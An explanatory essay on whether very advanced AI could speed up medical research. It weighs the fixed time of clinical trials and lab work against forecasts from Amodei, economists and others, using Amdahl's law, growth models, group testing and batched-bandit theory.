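# Will medical research still have to wait for physical experiments under very advanced AI?

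## How a treatment is tested, and what the dispute is about

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine that doctors can prescribe. Most of it consists of physical experiments, first on molecules and cells, then on animals, then on people. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026), a review of laboratory and computer models of the body, estimates that the whole process usually takes 10 to 15 years. Much of that time is spent waiting for cells to grow and for patients to take a drug long enough for any effect to appear.

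AI systems are quickly getting better at the thinking this work requires, but people disagree about how that will affect the time spent waiting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still predicts that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). Pharmaceutical executives and medical experts reply that AI cannot bypass clinical trials (experiments on people) or regulators' approval, according to Shrivastav in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. They see trials as the *bottleneck*, the step that sets the pace of the whole process, so speeding up the other steps gains little.

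### From target to approval

Suppose a team suspects that an overactive enzyme drives scarring in the lungs. The enzyme is then the *target*, the molecule in the body whose behaviour a drug is meant to change. Chemists look for a compound that blocks it, and biologists test the compound on the isolated enzyme and on cells in a dish, then in animals. *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, an account of how one antipsychotic drug went from laboratory to clinic, describes the usual order of the animal studies. Researchers first look for signs that the compound works, and if they see some, they test its safety in several species.

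Before testing the compound in people, the company must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details and trial plans. The agency's reviewers then have 30 days to let the trials start or put them on hold, according to *Step 3*, part of the FDA's public guide to clinical research. An ethics board must also approve the plans.

Human trials then come in three phases. In Phase 1, 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug over several months so that researchers can learn how much of it the body tolerates and which side effects appear quickly. In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug for up to two years. This gives early evidence of whether the drug works, but the FDA describes these studies as too small to settle that. They mostly add safety data and help the company design Phase 3, in which 300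 to 3,000 patients take part for one to four years. The company has to demonstrate a benefit in Phase 3, and rarer or slower side effects tend to show up during it. According to the guide, the company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies to sell the drug. FDA staff then review the whole file, and monitoring continues after approval (Phase 4).

Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, worked out averages for each stage from data covering 2000 to 2018. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* has newer success rates, for 2014 to 2023, and In Vivo's article of the same title puts the sample behind them at 10,954 programmes, each one a drug paired with a disease. Side by side:

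| Stage | People per trial | Months until next stage starts | Cash cost | Share that advance, 2000–2018 | Share that advance, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | – | 31.2 | $11.8m | 68.0% | – |
| Phase 1 | 51 | 16.6 | $7.1m | 60.2% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 235 | 27.2 | $21.0m | 35.9% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 630 | 25.9 | $89.3m | 65.5% | 55% |
| FDA review | – | 16.2 (to approval) | $2.6m | 88.3% | 92% |

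The months add up to 117, a little under ten years. They are counted from the start of one stage to the start of the next because phases overlap. Phase 3 itself lasts 38 months on average. Multiplying the older success rates gives 0.680 × 0.602 × 0.359 × 0.655 × 0.883 ≈ 0.085, so about one candidate in twelve gets from the start of laboratory and animal testing to approval. From the start of Phase 1, the same figures give 12.5%, compared with 6.7% in Norstella's data. The two datasets differ in too many ways to treat that gap as a trend, but Norstella's figure has fallen from 7.9% three years earlier. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate in both datasets. The Phase 3 success rate in the FDA's guide is only 25 to 30%, which neither dataset supports.

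Success rates and trial lengths vary widely around their averages, depending on the disease. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate the overall chance of success at 4.1% for cancer drugs and 17.8% for drugs for blood disorders. Phase 3 lasts almost five years for cancer drugs but under three for drugs that treat infections.

Developing one approved drug costs $172.7 million in cash, including studies after approval. Adding the cost of drugs that failed raises the total to $515.8 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, at 11% a year, raises it to $879.3 million. That forgone return is roughly two fifths of the full cost, so faster development would be much cheaper even if every experiment cost the same.

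IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts the median length of clinical development, the part that involves people, at 10 years in 2025. The older figures in the table imply about seven years for the same stage, but the methods differ, so I would not call the difference a trend.

The two figures come from different years and methods, so the gap between them does not measure a slowdown. IQVIA's figure is the better guide to the present. Adding the table's 31 months of earlier work gives a total of 12 to 13 years, within the usual 10 to 15.

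### Why trials compare groups

Suppose 100 patients take the lung drug for a year and 60 are no worse at the end. We can't tell from this result alone whether the drug did anything. Some of the 60 would have been stable without it, people in trials get closer care than usual, and hope changes how patients describe their breathing.

Researchers compare the treated patients with a *control group* of patients who have the same disease and are followed over the same year, but take a placebo (a dummy pill) or the existing treatment. If 60 out of 100 treated patients are no worse after the year, and 45 out of 100 controls are also no worse, the drug's apparent benefit is 15 patients in 100.

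Comparing two groups only works if they were alike to begin with. If doctors chose who got the new drug, they might give it to their fitter patients, or to the most desperate ones, and the groups would differ before the first dose. In a *randomised* trial, researchers assign treatments by chance. This evens out age, severity of illness, genes and everything else between the groups, except for chance differences, which matter less as the groups grow. Where they can, researchers also keep patients and doctors from knowing who is taking which pill.

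Randomisation accounts even for differences between patients that no one has thought to measure. Researchers need a control group because they don't know what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug. An AI model that could reliably predict this for each patient would make the control group unnecessary. To replace the whole trial, it would also have to predict what the drug does.

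### What "very advanced AI" means here

In arguments about AI and medicine, some people picture a program that suggests molecules, while others picture something closer to a new scientific workforce. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the workforce, and its definition of "powerful AI" is the most detailed in the dispute. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots. Its owners can run millions of copies, separately or together, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology*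 in January 2026.

He also allows that powerful AI may still have to wait for the physical world to respond, and he lists the fixed speed of cells and animals among the things that could hold it back.

*Superintelligence* is a stronger term, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking. Some of the arguments for doing without experiments work only if AI reaches that level.

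Today's drug-design tools do much less. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, looked at small companies whose use of AI the IQVIA Institute had verified. Most of their programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target biologists already knew. A smaller share used it to find the target, and a handful did both. The FDA has received more than 500 applications with some AI component since 2016, but DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026) points out that these include uses such as choosing doses and checking manufacturing quality, so the total is not a count of drugs invented by AI.

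DeepTech also describes an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which its general-purpose model Claude operated a set of specialised programs and designed new proteins that bind to several targets. Claude's role looks more like a scientist's than a tool's, so the line between the two is starting to blur. But the experiment only produced candidates at the very start of drug development. Primack and Rychlewski report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026) that drugs that came from AI still run into the same trouble in Phase 2 as other drugs. Their finding is good evidence about tools that speed up the search for molecules, but rather weak evidence about an AI that could plan and direct the entire research programme.

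### Three questions in one

"Will medicine still have to wait for experiments?" runs together three questions, and the answers can come apart.

Researchers can sometimes skip an experiment already. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi give the example of biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological medicines. Laboratory instruments can compare a copy with the original so closely that a further trial of its benefit may add little. They contrast this with an Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target that no one has ever tested in people, where they argue that no algorithm's prediction, however confident, can replace a trial. The two cases differ in how much people already know, and AI might add to that knowledge.

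**Do the experiments have to come one after another?** A *serial experiment* is one that researchers cannot design or start until they have the result of an earlier one. Millions of AI copies could raise *throughput*, the number of projects finished per year, without shortening *latency*, the time each project takes from start to result. But some steps are run in sequence only by convention. Phase 2 followed by Phase 3 typically takes 6.7 years, while *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes 37 months for a design that merges the two, using data from a trial in the nerve disease ALS. The randomised part of that trial followed patients for only six months, so the saving may not carry over to diseases that progress more slowly.

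Part of the dispute is whether biology or rules and organisation set the delay. Clinical development took a median of 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 in 2025, and the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Human biology did not change between those years, but the mix of diseases under study did, and a larger share of cancer trials explains part of the increase. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials also grew by three months, and those gaps are largely due to decisions and preparation. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, expects regulation and the slow work of running trials to hold medicine back more than ever as AI improves. Enrolment time is hard to attribute to either cause, because it depends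 on how many people have the disease as well as on paperwork and staff.

### Four positions

Some argue that biology sets a long minimum time for testing a treatment. Ruxandra Teslo, who trained as a genomics researcher and campaigns for faster trials, takes this view of slow diseases. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, she argues that a better drug does not make its trial quicker, because patients still need time to respond. She also blames rules and logistics for much of the delay.

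Amodei accepts that there is a minimum time but thinks it is short. He estimates about a year per drug from start to finish, with many projects running in parallel, so he expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of superintelligence, expect intelligence to replace most experiments. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for a result. But they think such minds would learn far more from existing data and find quicker tests for the remaining questions.

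The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects simulation to replace trials. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how* (2024), he forecast that by the end of the 2020s biological simulators would produce some key safety and efficacy data in hours.

These people are talking about different levels of AI. Amodei's estimate is for powerful AI, and Teslo is answering him directly. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about minds that think thousands of times faster than people do. Amodei could be right about the first few years of powerful AI while Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what a later superintelligence could do.

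## How much faster thinking can speed up a process with slow steps

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. Many processors can share some parts of a program, but other parts have to run in order on a single processor, so adding more doesn't speed those up. The same arithmetic applies to any process in which only some steps get faster. This is the simplest form of the argument that experiments will hold back medicine however capable AI becomes.

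Suppose the steps that get faster used to take up a share p of the total time, and they now run s times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and S approaches but never passes 1/(1 − p), a ceiling that depends only on the slow steps.

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 5 for discovery and 7 for trials and review. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, those 5 years become 6 months and the total falls to 7.5 years, which is 1.6 times faster. Making discovery instant would save only another 6 months, bringing the total to 7 years, or 1.7 times faster than the original 12.

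The real split may be less favourable. In Sertkaya and colleagues' averages, laboratory and animal work takes 31 of 117 months, so finishing it instantly would make the whole process only 1.4 times faster. Some of that early work is physical. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) models a speed-up of about 100 times for mainly cognitive research tasks. For physical tasks, it cites reports that robotic laboratories could bring gains of 10 to 100 times, mostly in materials discovery and chemical synthesis. Robots can speed up chemistry by working all night, but they can't shorten an experiment that has to wait for mice to age.

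Even if discovery were instant, trials and review would have to shrink from 7 years to 1.2 for the whole process to go ten times faster. We can't use Amdahl's law to determine whether that is possible, because it gives the maximum speedup for a fixed set of slow steps, and much of the dispute is about whether AI could remove some of those steps.

### Latency and throughput

Amdahl's law limits how far latency, the wait for one project, can fall, but it doesn't limit throughput, the number of projects finished in a given time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, discusses Amdahl's law alongside John Gustafson's 1988 reply. Gustafson argued that people with more processors can tackle more problems in the same time, even if no single problem gets done sooner.

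Suppose a country starts 100 drug programmes a year instead of one, and each still needs 7 years of trials and review. For the first 7 years, the country still gets one result a year. After that, it gets 100 a year, but each takes as long as before.

Testing more drugs at once can still shorten the wait for a patient who needs any drug that works, because most candidates fail. About one in twelve gets from the start of laboratory testing to approval. A company that tried them one at a time would need twelve attempts on average, while a company that tried 30 at once would have a 93% chance of at least one success in the first round. That figure assumes that the drugs succeed or fail independently, and often they don't. If all 30 act on the same wrong target, they all fail, and the next round can't start until somebody learns that the target was wrong.

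Trials that run side by side also compete for patients and staff. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI software could match patients to trials by screening their health records, which staff now do largely by hand. The paper also predicts that some fields will speed up far more than others, depending on how well they can remove the bottleneck of checking results. In mathematics, a program can check a proof written in a formal language with little effort, but there is no comparable way yet to check the claim that a drug works.

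### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use the term "marginal return" for the extra output from one more unit of labour or capital when everything else stays the same. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He proposes asking, in the same way, what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

He lists five limits. Cells, animals and the rest of the outside world move at their own speed. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In some complex or chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. People also impose limits through their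 habits and through laws, such as those on clinical trials. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics.

Amodei thinks the main obstacles in biology are the speed of the physical world, data and complexity, and that human limits also matter once trials begin. He thinks the problem with the data is more its quality than its quantity, because biologists rarely get a clean measurement of one effect, separate from the thousands of other things going on in a cell.

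So far his account resembles Amdahl's law, but he also expects AI to loosen these limits over time. It might develop cell experiments that replace work on live animals, or improve the science enough to make human trials less necessary. It might also help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. In the 12-year example, the 7 slow years would then start to shrink too.

He doesn't expect the limits to disappear, though. In a footnote, he accepts that AI will probably build better AI, but predicts that this will have a smaller effect than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would still determine the speed of progress.

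### A century of biology in five to ten years

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He bases this on his estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from them.

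The "more than half" is a guess, and the argument also depends on the claim that the rest of progress follows from the major discoveries. Suppose these discoveries account for exactly half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the rest of biology continues at its current pace. If the two halves simply add up, progress is 5.5 times as fast. If every advance needs both, one after the other, progress is about 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The work that follows a discovery can take many years. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it about 11 years later, in late 2023.

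Amodei argues that a shortage of talent limits major discoveries, since the same few people often make several of them and many successful projects were small or unpromising at the start. This suggests that skill matters more than money or luck. But scientists who make one big discovery also tend to get better laboratories and students, which makes a second one easier.

He also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. He writes that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. But they spent part of that time finding out what CRISPR was. They had first noticed it as odd repeated sequences, and it took until 2007 for an experiment to confirm that bacteria use these to fight viruses. A brilliant biologist might have guessed this sooner but would still have had to check. mRNA vaccines are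 a better example for his argument, because a lack of support from other scientists delayed them by years. Looking back at successes also makes discovery seem easier than it was, since nobody lists the equally promising ideas that led nowhere.

Amodei's last premise is that many of these discoveries, "perhaps most", don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. He gives no count. Even if he is right about most of them, the longest chain of dependent discoveries limits how soon the last discovery in it can be made. If 90 out of 100 discoveries are independent and the other 10 must be made one after another, at a year each, the last of those 10 still takes ten years.

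The same kind of delay makes him doubt that 100 years of progress could happen in one year. Too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratories. Yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Both forecasts imply an average speed-up of at least 100 times, so the difference between them comes from the fixed wait for each round of experiments, not from how much work AI does. Several rounds fit into ten years, but hardly any fit into one.

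The forecast therefore depends heavily on how long each round of drug development takes. If a drug needs about a year from start to finish, as Amodei assumes, researchers could fail, learn from it and try again several times within the decade. If it still takes 12 years, as it does today, a project started on the first day of powerful AI would not finish within the decade. Teslo disputes Amodei's suggestion that trials might take one year, and it is also unknown how many rounds must happen one after another.

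### The economists' version

Amodei's question about marginal returns has a mathematical answer, given some assumptions. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks and asks what happens when AI becomes extremely good at some of them. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, combines the output r of each task into a rate of progress:

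progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

θ (theta) measures how much high productivity in one task can make up for low productivity in another. At θ = 1, the formula is an ordinary average. At θ = −1, it is a harmonic mean, the average used in Amdahl's law, and as θ falls further, the weakest task counts for more. If two equally important tasks both start with a productivity of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

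Jones takes θ = −1 and assumes that a third of the research budget goes on machines and other non-labour costs, roughly the share in official US and OECD statistics. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give 1.5, but the team also no longer has to spend a third of its money on those tasks, so it can spend 1.5 times as much on the others, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

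Shifting money in this way works less well for a drug trial. A company can recruit patients faster by paying more hospitals, but it can't shorten a year of follow-up by spending more. The model may therefore be too optimistic about trials.

Progress can go much faster if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. Jones gives the results for 25% and 90%, and the other rows follow from his formula:

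| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These ceilings assume that AI and lab machines, such as microscopes and centrifuges, are all infinitely good at their tasks. If half of the machine tasks don't improve, the last figure falls from 225 to about 18 under the same formulas.

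In this model, the range of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With θ = −1, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI has taken over about half of the human tasks. Amodei would reply that his virtual biologist does nearly all of them, since it can run robots and direct human assistants. But it would still have to wait for the results of its experiments. Jones names drug development as a field where experiments make up a large share of the work, and where progress "may accelerate modestly despite super-intelligence". He also points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made one important task radically faster without speeding up drug design very much.

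The evidence that θ is about −1 comes partly from earlier work in which Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Their estimates were below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median field. But they compared teams made up of different people, and nobody knows whether the same value would hold for millions of AI scientists. Jones also gives an example from economics, his own subject. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly that much.

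He expects a second bottleneck in health because people depend on many organs. A cure for cancer adds less to life expectancy if heart disease and dementia remain. This counts against forecasts of much longer lives, such as Amodei's suggestion that human lifespan could double. The bottleneck matters less to someone who has one disease and needs one drug.

Other economists apply the same reasoning to the entire economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth won't accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold the others back. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this idea into a model of US growth since the 1950s. The paper projects output only 4% higher by 2040, according to Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Coey thinks disagreement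 over weak links explains most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts.

### The case for a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about technology in general. They use a standard growth model in which ideas get harder to find and researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work. In that model, research effort would have to grow roughly 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. They expect far more growth than that, even in their conservative scenario, where research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. That would be enough for over 300 years of progress at today's rate.

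That calculation treats research as pure thought. To allow for equipment and manual work, they multiply thinking raised to the power 0.7 by physical inputs raised to the power 0.3. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function, and it corresponds to θ = 0 in Benjamin Jones's model. Suppose thinking grows ten-million-fold and physical inputs don't grow at all. Effective research effort then rises about 79,000-fold with θ = 0, but with θ = −1 and the same weights it can never rise more than 3.3-fold, however much thinking grows. Most of the disagreement between the two papers comes down to the value of θ, and Jones at least has estimates of it.

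In addition to the formula, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best ones and analysing every result. AI could also reanalyse existing data, use simulations in some fields, and manage human workers (and later robots) who run more experiments in parallel. Most of this would raise throughput, but only better experiments and simulations would reduce the number of times researchers have to wait.

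In a footnote, they test what happens if waiting for experiments does become the main limit. They assume that AI researchers first do the work that can run in parallel, until almost everything left depends on experiments that must be done in sequence. Technology then improves by about 20% a year, not far above the roughly 15% that they count as a tenfold acceleration. This calculation leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear".

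MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion is about overall progress, averaged across fields. They argue that the world could therefore see a century's worth in a decade with no medical progress at all. They expect a smaller speed-up in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. They also write that lags of a few years would delay the century of progress but not prevent it. That is true of the total, but a delay of a few years can matter a great deal to someone who is already ill.

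### Estimates for particular treatments

All these models use broad quantities such as "research effort" and "years of progress". In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), Epoch AI complains that people have given a lot of thought to how capable AI might become and almost none to how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes that some people pick one technology, define it concretely, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimate the time or resources needed. They could then change the assumptions to see how the estimate changes.

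The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with plenty of robot labour. Binder calculated that the system could double in size within weeks.

Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, it is still useful to estimate what a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could do, because anything they could develop within a few years, smarter AIs could too. The group also points to engineers who worked out what was possible long before anyone built it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires, 41 years before a rocket got to space. Epoch AI admits that it selected successful predictions to make the point. Those predictions could also be made mostly from known physics, while a drug's effect on a patient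 is much harder to calculate.

A medical version could start with the lung-scarring drug. Someone would have to define success and the expected size of the effect, then estimate how long each stage would take with, say, a million AI scientists working at 50 times human speed, first under today's rules and then under looser ones. Amodei's figure of about a year per drug comes closest to such an estimate, but he doesn't break it down by stage, so it is hard to tell which parts of the present 12 years he expects to be eliminated.

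## Which experiments have to follow one another

How long a research project takes depends on how many rounds of experiments it needs, as well as on how long each round lasts. A project's *serial depth* is the number of rounds in which each experiment needs the result of the previous one. If every round takes equally long, then

total time ≥ serial depth × latency

Eight rounds of experiments that must run one after another take at least 8 years if each round lasts one year, and at least 56 if each lasts seven. Extra AI scientists can shorten the total below these minimums only by reducing the number of rounds or the length of each one.

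Rounds usually differ in length, so the minimum time is the sum of the waits along the chain that takes longest. Amodei estimates that experiments take days or weeks in cells, months or more in animals, and years in people, or decades for long-term outcomes. If the lung-scarring drug needed ten rounds in cells at two weeks each, two in mice at six months each, and two in patients at two years each, the waits would add up to about 5.4 years. Cutting one patient round would save two years, compared with about four months for cutting nine of the ten cell rounds.

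Amodei thinks scientists have to repeat experiments an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic. He guesses that drugs take "a few tries". But researchers also run some experiments one after another when they don't have to.

### One active compound in a thousand

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds blocks the lung enzyme. Testing them separately takes 1,000 tests, but researchers can also test many compounds in one mixture. In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples in this way to find syphilis among American conscripts.

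*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) describes an efficient version called binary splitting. Researchers test a mixture of 500 of the 1,000 compounds. If it blocks the enzyme, the active compound is in the mixture, and if not, it is in the other 500. They then split the remaining 500 in half and test again. Ten tests are enough to find the active compound, because halving ten times can narrow 1,024 (2^10) compounds to one. Each mixture depends on the previous result, so the serial depth is ten. If a test takes a week, the search takes ten weeks.

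Ten tests run at the same time can give the same answer in one week. Researchers number the compounds from 1 to 1,000 and write each number in binary, using ten digits. A compound goes into test 1 if its first digit is 1, into test 2 if its second digit is 1, and so on. Compound 613 is 1001100101 in binary. If it is the active one, only tests 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 come out positive, so the results give the binary digits of its number. This reduces the serial depth from ten to one with no extra tests. No scheme could guarantee the answer with nine tests, since nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

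The method gets harder to use when several compounds are active. Compounds 5 and 10 are 0000000101 and 0000001010 in binary, so together they turn the last four tests positive. Compound 15 would give the same result, so researchers would identify the wrong compound. They can detect the problem by adding ten more tests, each containing the compounds left out of one of the original ten. One active compound makes exactly ten of the 20 tests positive, and two or more make at least eleven positive. To find all the active compounds, researchers can run many of these 20-test sets at once, each on a different random selection of compounds, and use the results from the sets that contain only one active compound.

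If 15 of the 1,000 compounds are active, no method can be guaranteed to find them all with fewer than 110 tests, and the bounds in *Group Testing* imply that a single round needs at least 222 to guarantee it. If researchers accept a small chance of error, a single round can take far fewer tests. For very large collections, it then needs hardly more tests than a long sequence does, provided that active compounds are rare (fewer than about n^0.41 out of n, or 17 in 1,000). Aldridge (2012), in *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback*, had already concluded that using earlier results to choose each test "does not help much".

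Noise also increases the number of tests needed more than the number of rounds. If each result has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 60% of the time, and one mistake in the last digit turns 613 into 612. Running five copies of each test and taking the majority result raises the chance of a correct answer to almost 99%, and all 50 tests still fit into one week. This assumes that the errors are independent, but all five copies would fail together if the active compound were too dilute in a mixture of 500 or if another compound interfered with it. The theory is also less complete for noisy tests. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) noted that there had been surprisingly little work on how much it helps to adapt tests as noisy results come in.

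The binary code also needs a full list of candidates before the first test. If all ten results are negative, chemists have to make new compounds, and they may need those results to decide what to make. Sometimes the right explanation isn't on anyone's list. *Levers for Biological Progress* (McCarty, 2024) quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, about a project in his laboratory that kept failing. After six months, the team found that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with an enzyme. A quicker thinker might have suspected the gasket within days, but probably not before the first experiment failed.

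### How few rounds are enough

Mathematicians have proved how many rounds it takes to choose well among a fixed set of treatments. They call this a *batched bandit* problem, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. A doctor with K treatments treats T patients in M batches and sees the results only at the end of each batch. The *regret* is the total benefit that patients lose by not getting the best treatment.

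Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, proved that with the best possible method, the worst-case regret grows roughly as

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

For 10,000 patients, the formula gives:

| Rounds (M) | Power of T | Regret compared with unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 times |
| 2 | 2/3 | 4.6 times |
| 3 | 4/7 | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1.4 times |
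| 5 | 16/31 | 1.2 times |
| Unlimited | 1/2 | 1 |

These ratios are only a guide, because the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. But most of the benefit of learning along the way comes from the first few rounds. The number of rounds needed to get close to the best possible regret grows as log log T, so squaring the number of patients adds only about one round.

In a trial with three rounds, the doctor first gives every treatment to equal numbers of patients and drops the treatments that look clearly worse. The doctor does the same with the remaining treatments in the second round, then gives everyone in the last round the treatment with the best average so far. With 10,000 patients, the first round would end after about 190 patients and the second after about 2,700. Gao and colleagues also proved that deciding the size of each round during the trial hardly improves on fixing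 all the sizes in advance.

Doing nearly as well as possible even when some treatments are much better than others is a stricter goal. It takes more rounds, and the number grows roughly in proportion to log T. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) covers the case of two treatments. It notes that clinical practice often allows far fewer, so it focuses on two, three or four rounds.

Medical research breaks several of the assumptions behind these proofs:

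- The treatments are all known at the start. Drug developers often design the next drug because the last one failed.
- Every patient's result comes from the same unchanging odds. Viruses mutate, and ordinary care improves.
- All the results of one batch arrive before the next batch begins. Survival can take years to measure.
- A batch can be any size. Nobody would give a new drug to thousands of people before a few dozen had taken it safely.

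So the theorems are good evidence that researchers can pick the best of several known treatments in a few rounds, but they don't cover how many rounds it takes to come up with a treatment worth testing.

### Trading thought for experiments

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways in which thought can replace experiments. They don't apply the list to medicine, but each item has a medical counterpart.

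Sometimes the answer is already in the existing data. By 1973, eight trials had produced good evidence that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, prevents deaths after heart attacks. Few doctors drew that conclusion, and researchers ran another 25 trials, with more than 34,000 patients, over the next 15 years. Better thinking could have made many of the later trials unnecessary and saved many lives, but it would still have needed the evidence from the first eight, which tested the drug on patients.

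A clever scientist may also find a faster test that is just as reliable. Doctors used to grow tuberculosis bacteria for weeks to find out whether the drug rifampicin would kill them. A genetic test now takes about two hours to detect the mutations that cause resistance. Researchers first had to check it against the slow method, but only once.

Another option is to run many quick, less reliable tests side by side. Covid testing partly did this. Aldridge and colleagues describe how rapid home tests became more useful than pooled laboratory tests, even though they missed more infections, because people could get them easily and see the result at once. But repeating a test only removes errors that vary from one test to the next. If the errors of any two tests have a correlation of 0.25, no number of tests can give more information than four independent ones. Experiments on mice share every difference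 between mice and people, so a thousand of them can all be wrong in the same way.

Researchers can also test several things at once and work out the effect of each afterwards. In a trial published in 1988, 17,187 heart attack patients received streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither, so researchers could answer two questions in the time it takes to answer one. Doing the same with ten drugs would produce 1,024 combinations, and few people would agree to take ten untested drugs together.

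Yudkowsky and Soares's most futuristic suggestion is to build something that does the experiments faster. They imagine ordering a single bacterium that can make every drug a researcher wants to try, or one that responds to radio signals from an AI. Using bacteria to make drugs isn't far-fetched, since engineered microbes already make the world's insulin. Researchers could then make drugs faster, but the patients in the lung trial would still have to take the drug for a year.

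Finally, people can skip a test by preparing for every likely answer. Doctors who suspect bacterial meningitis give antibiotics that kill several kinds of bacteria, because waiting a day or more for a laboratory to identify the bacteria could be fatal. They can do this because earlier trials showed that each antibiotic was reasonably safe. Yudkowsky and Soares's own example is GPS. The test satellite that engineers launched in 1977 had one clock with a correction for Einstein's theory that they could switch on, although Yudkowsky and Soares describe the satellites as having two clocks, one with the correction and one without. The engineers left the correction off for about 20 days, saw the clock run fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched it on. Preparing for both answers let them launch without knowing which was right, but they still did the experiment.

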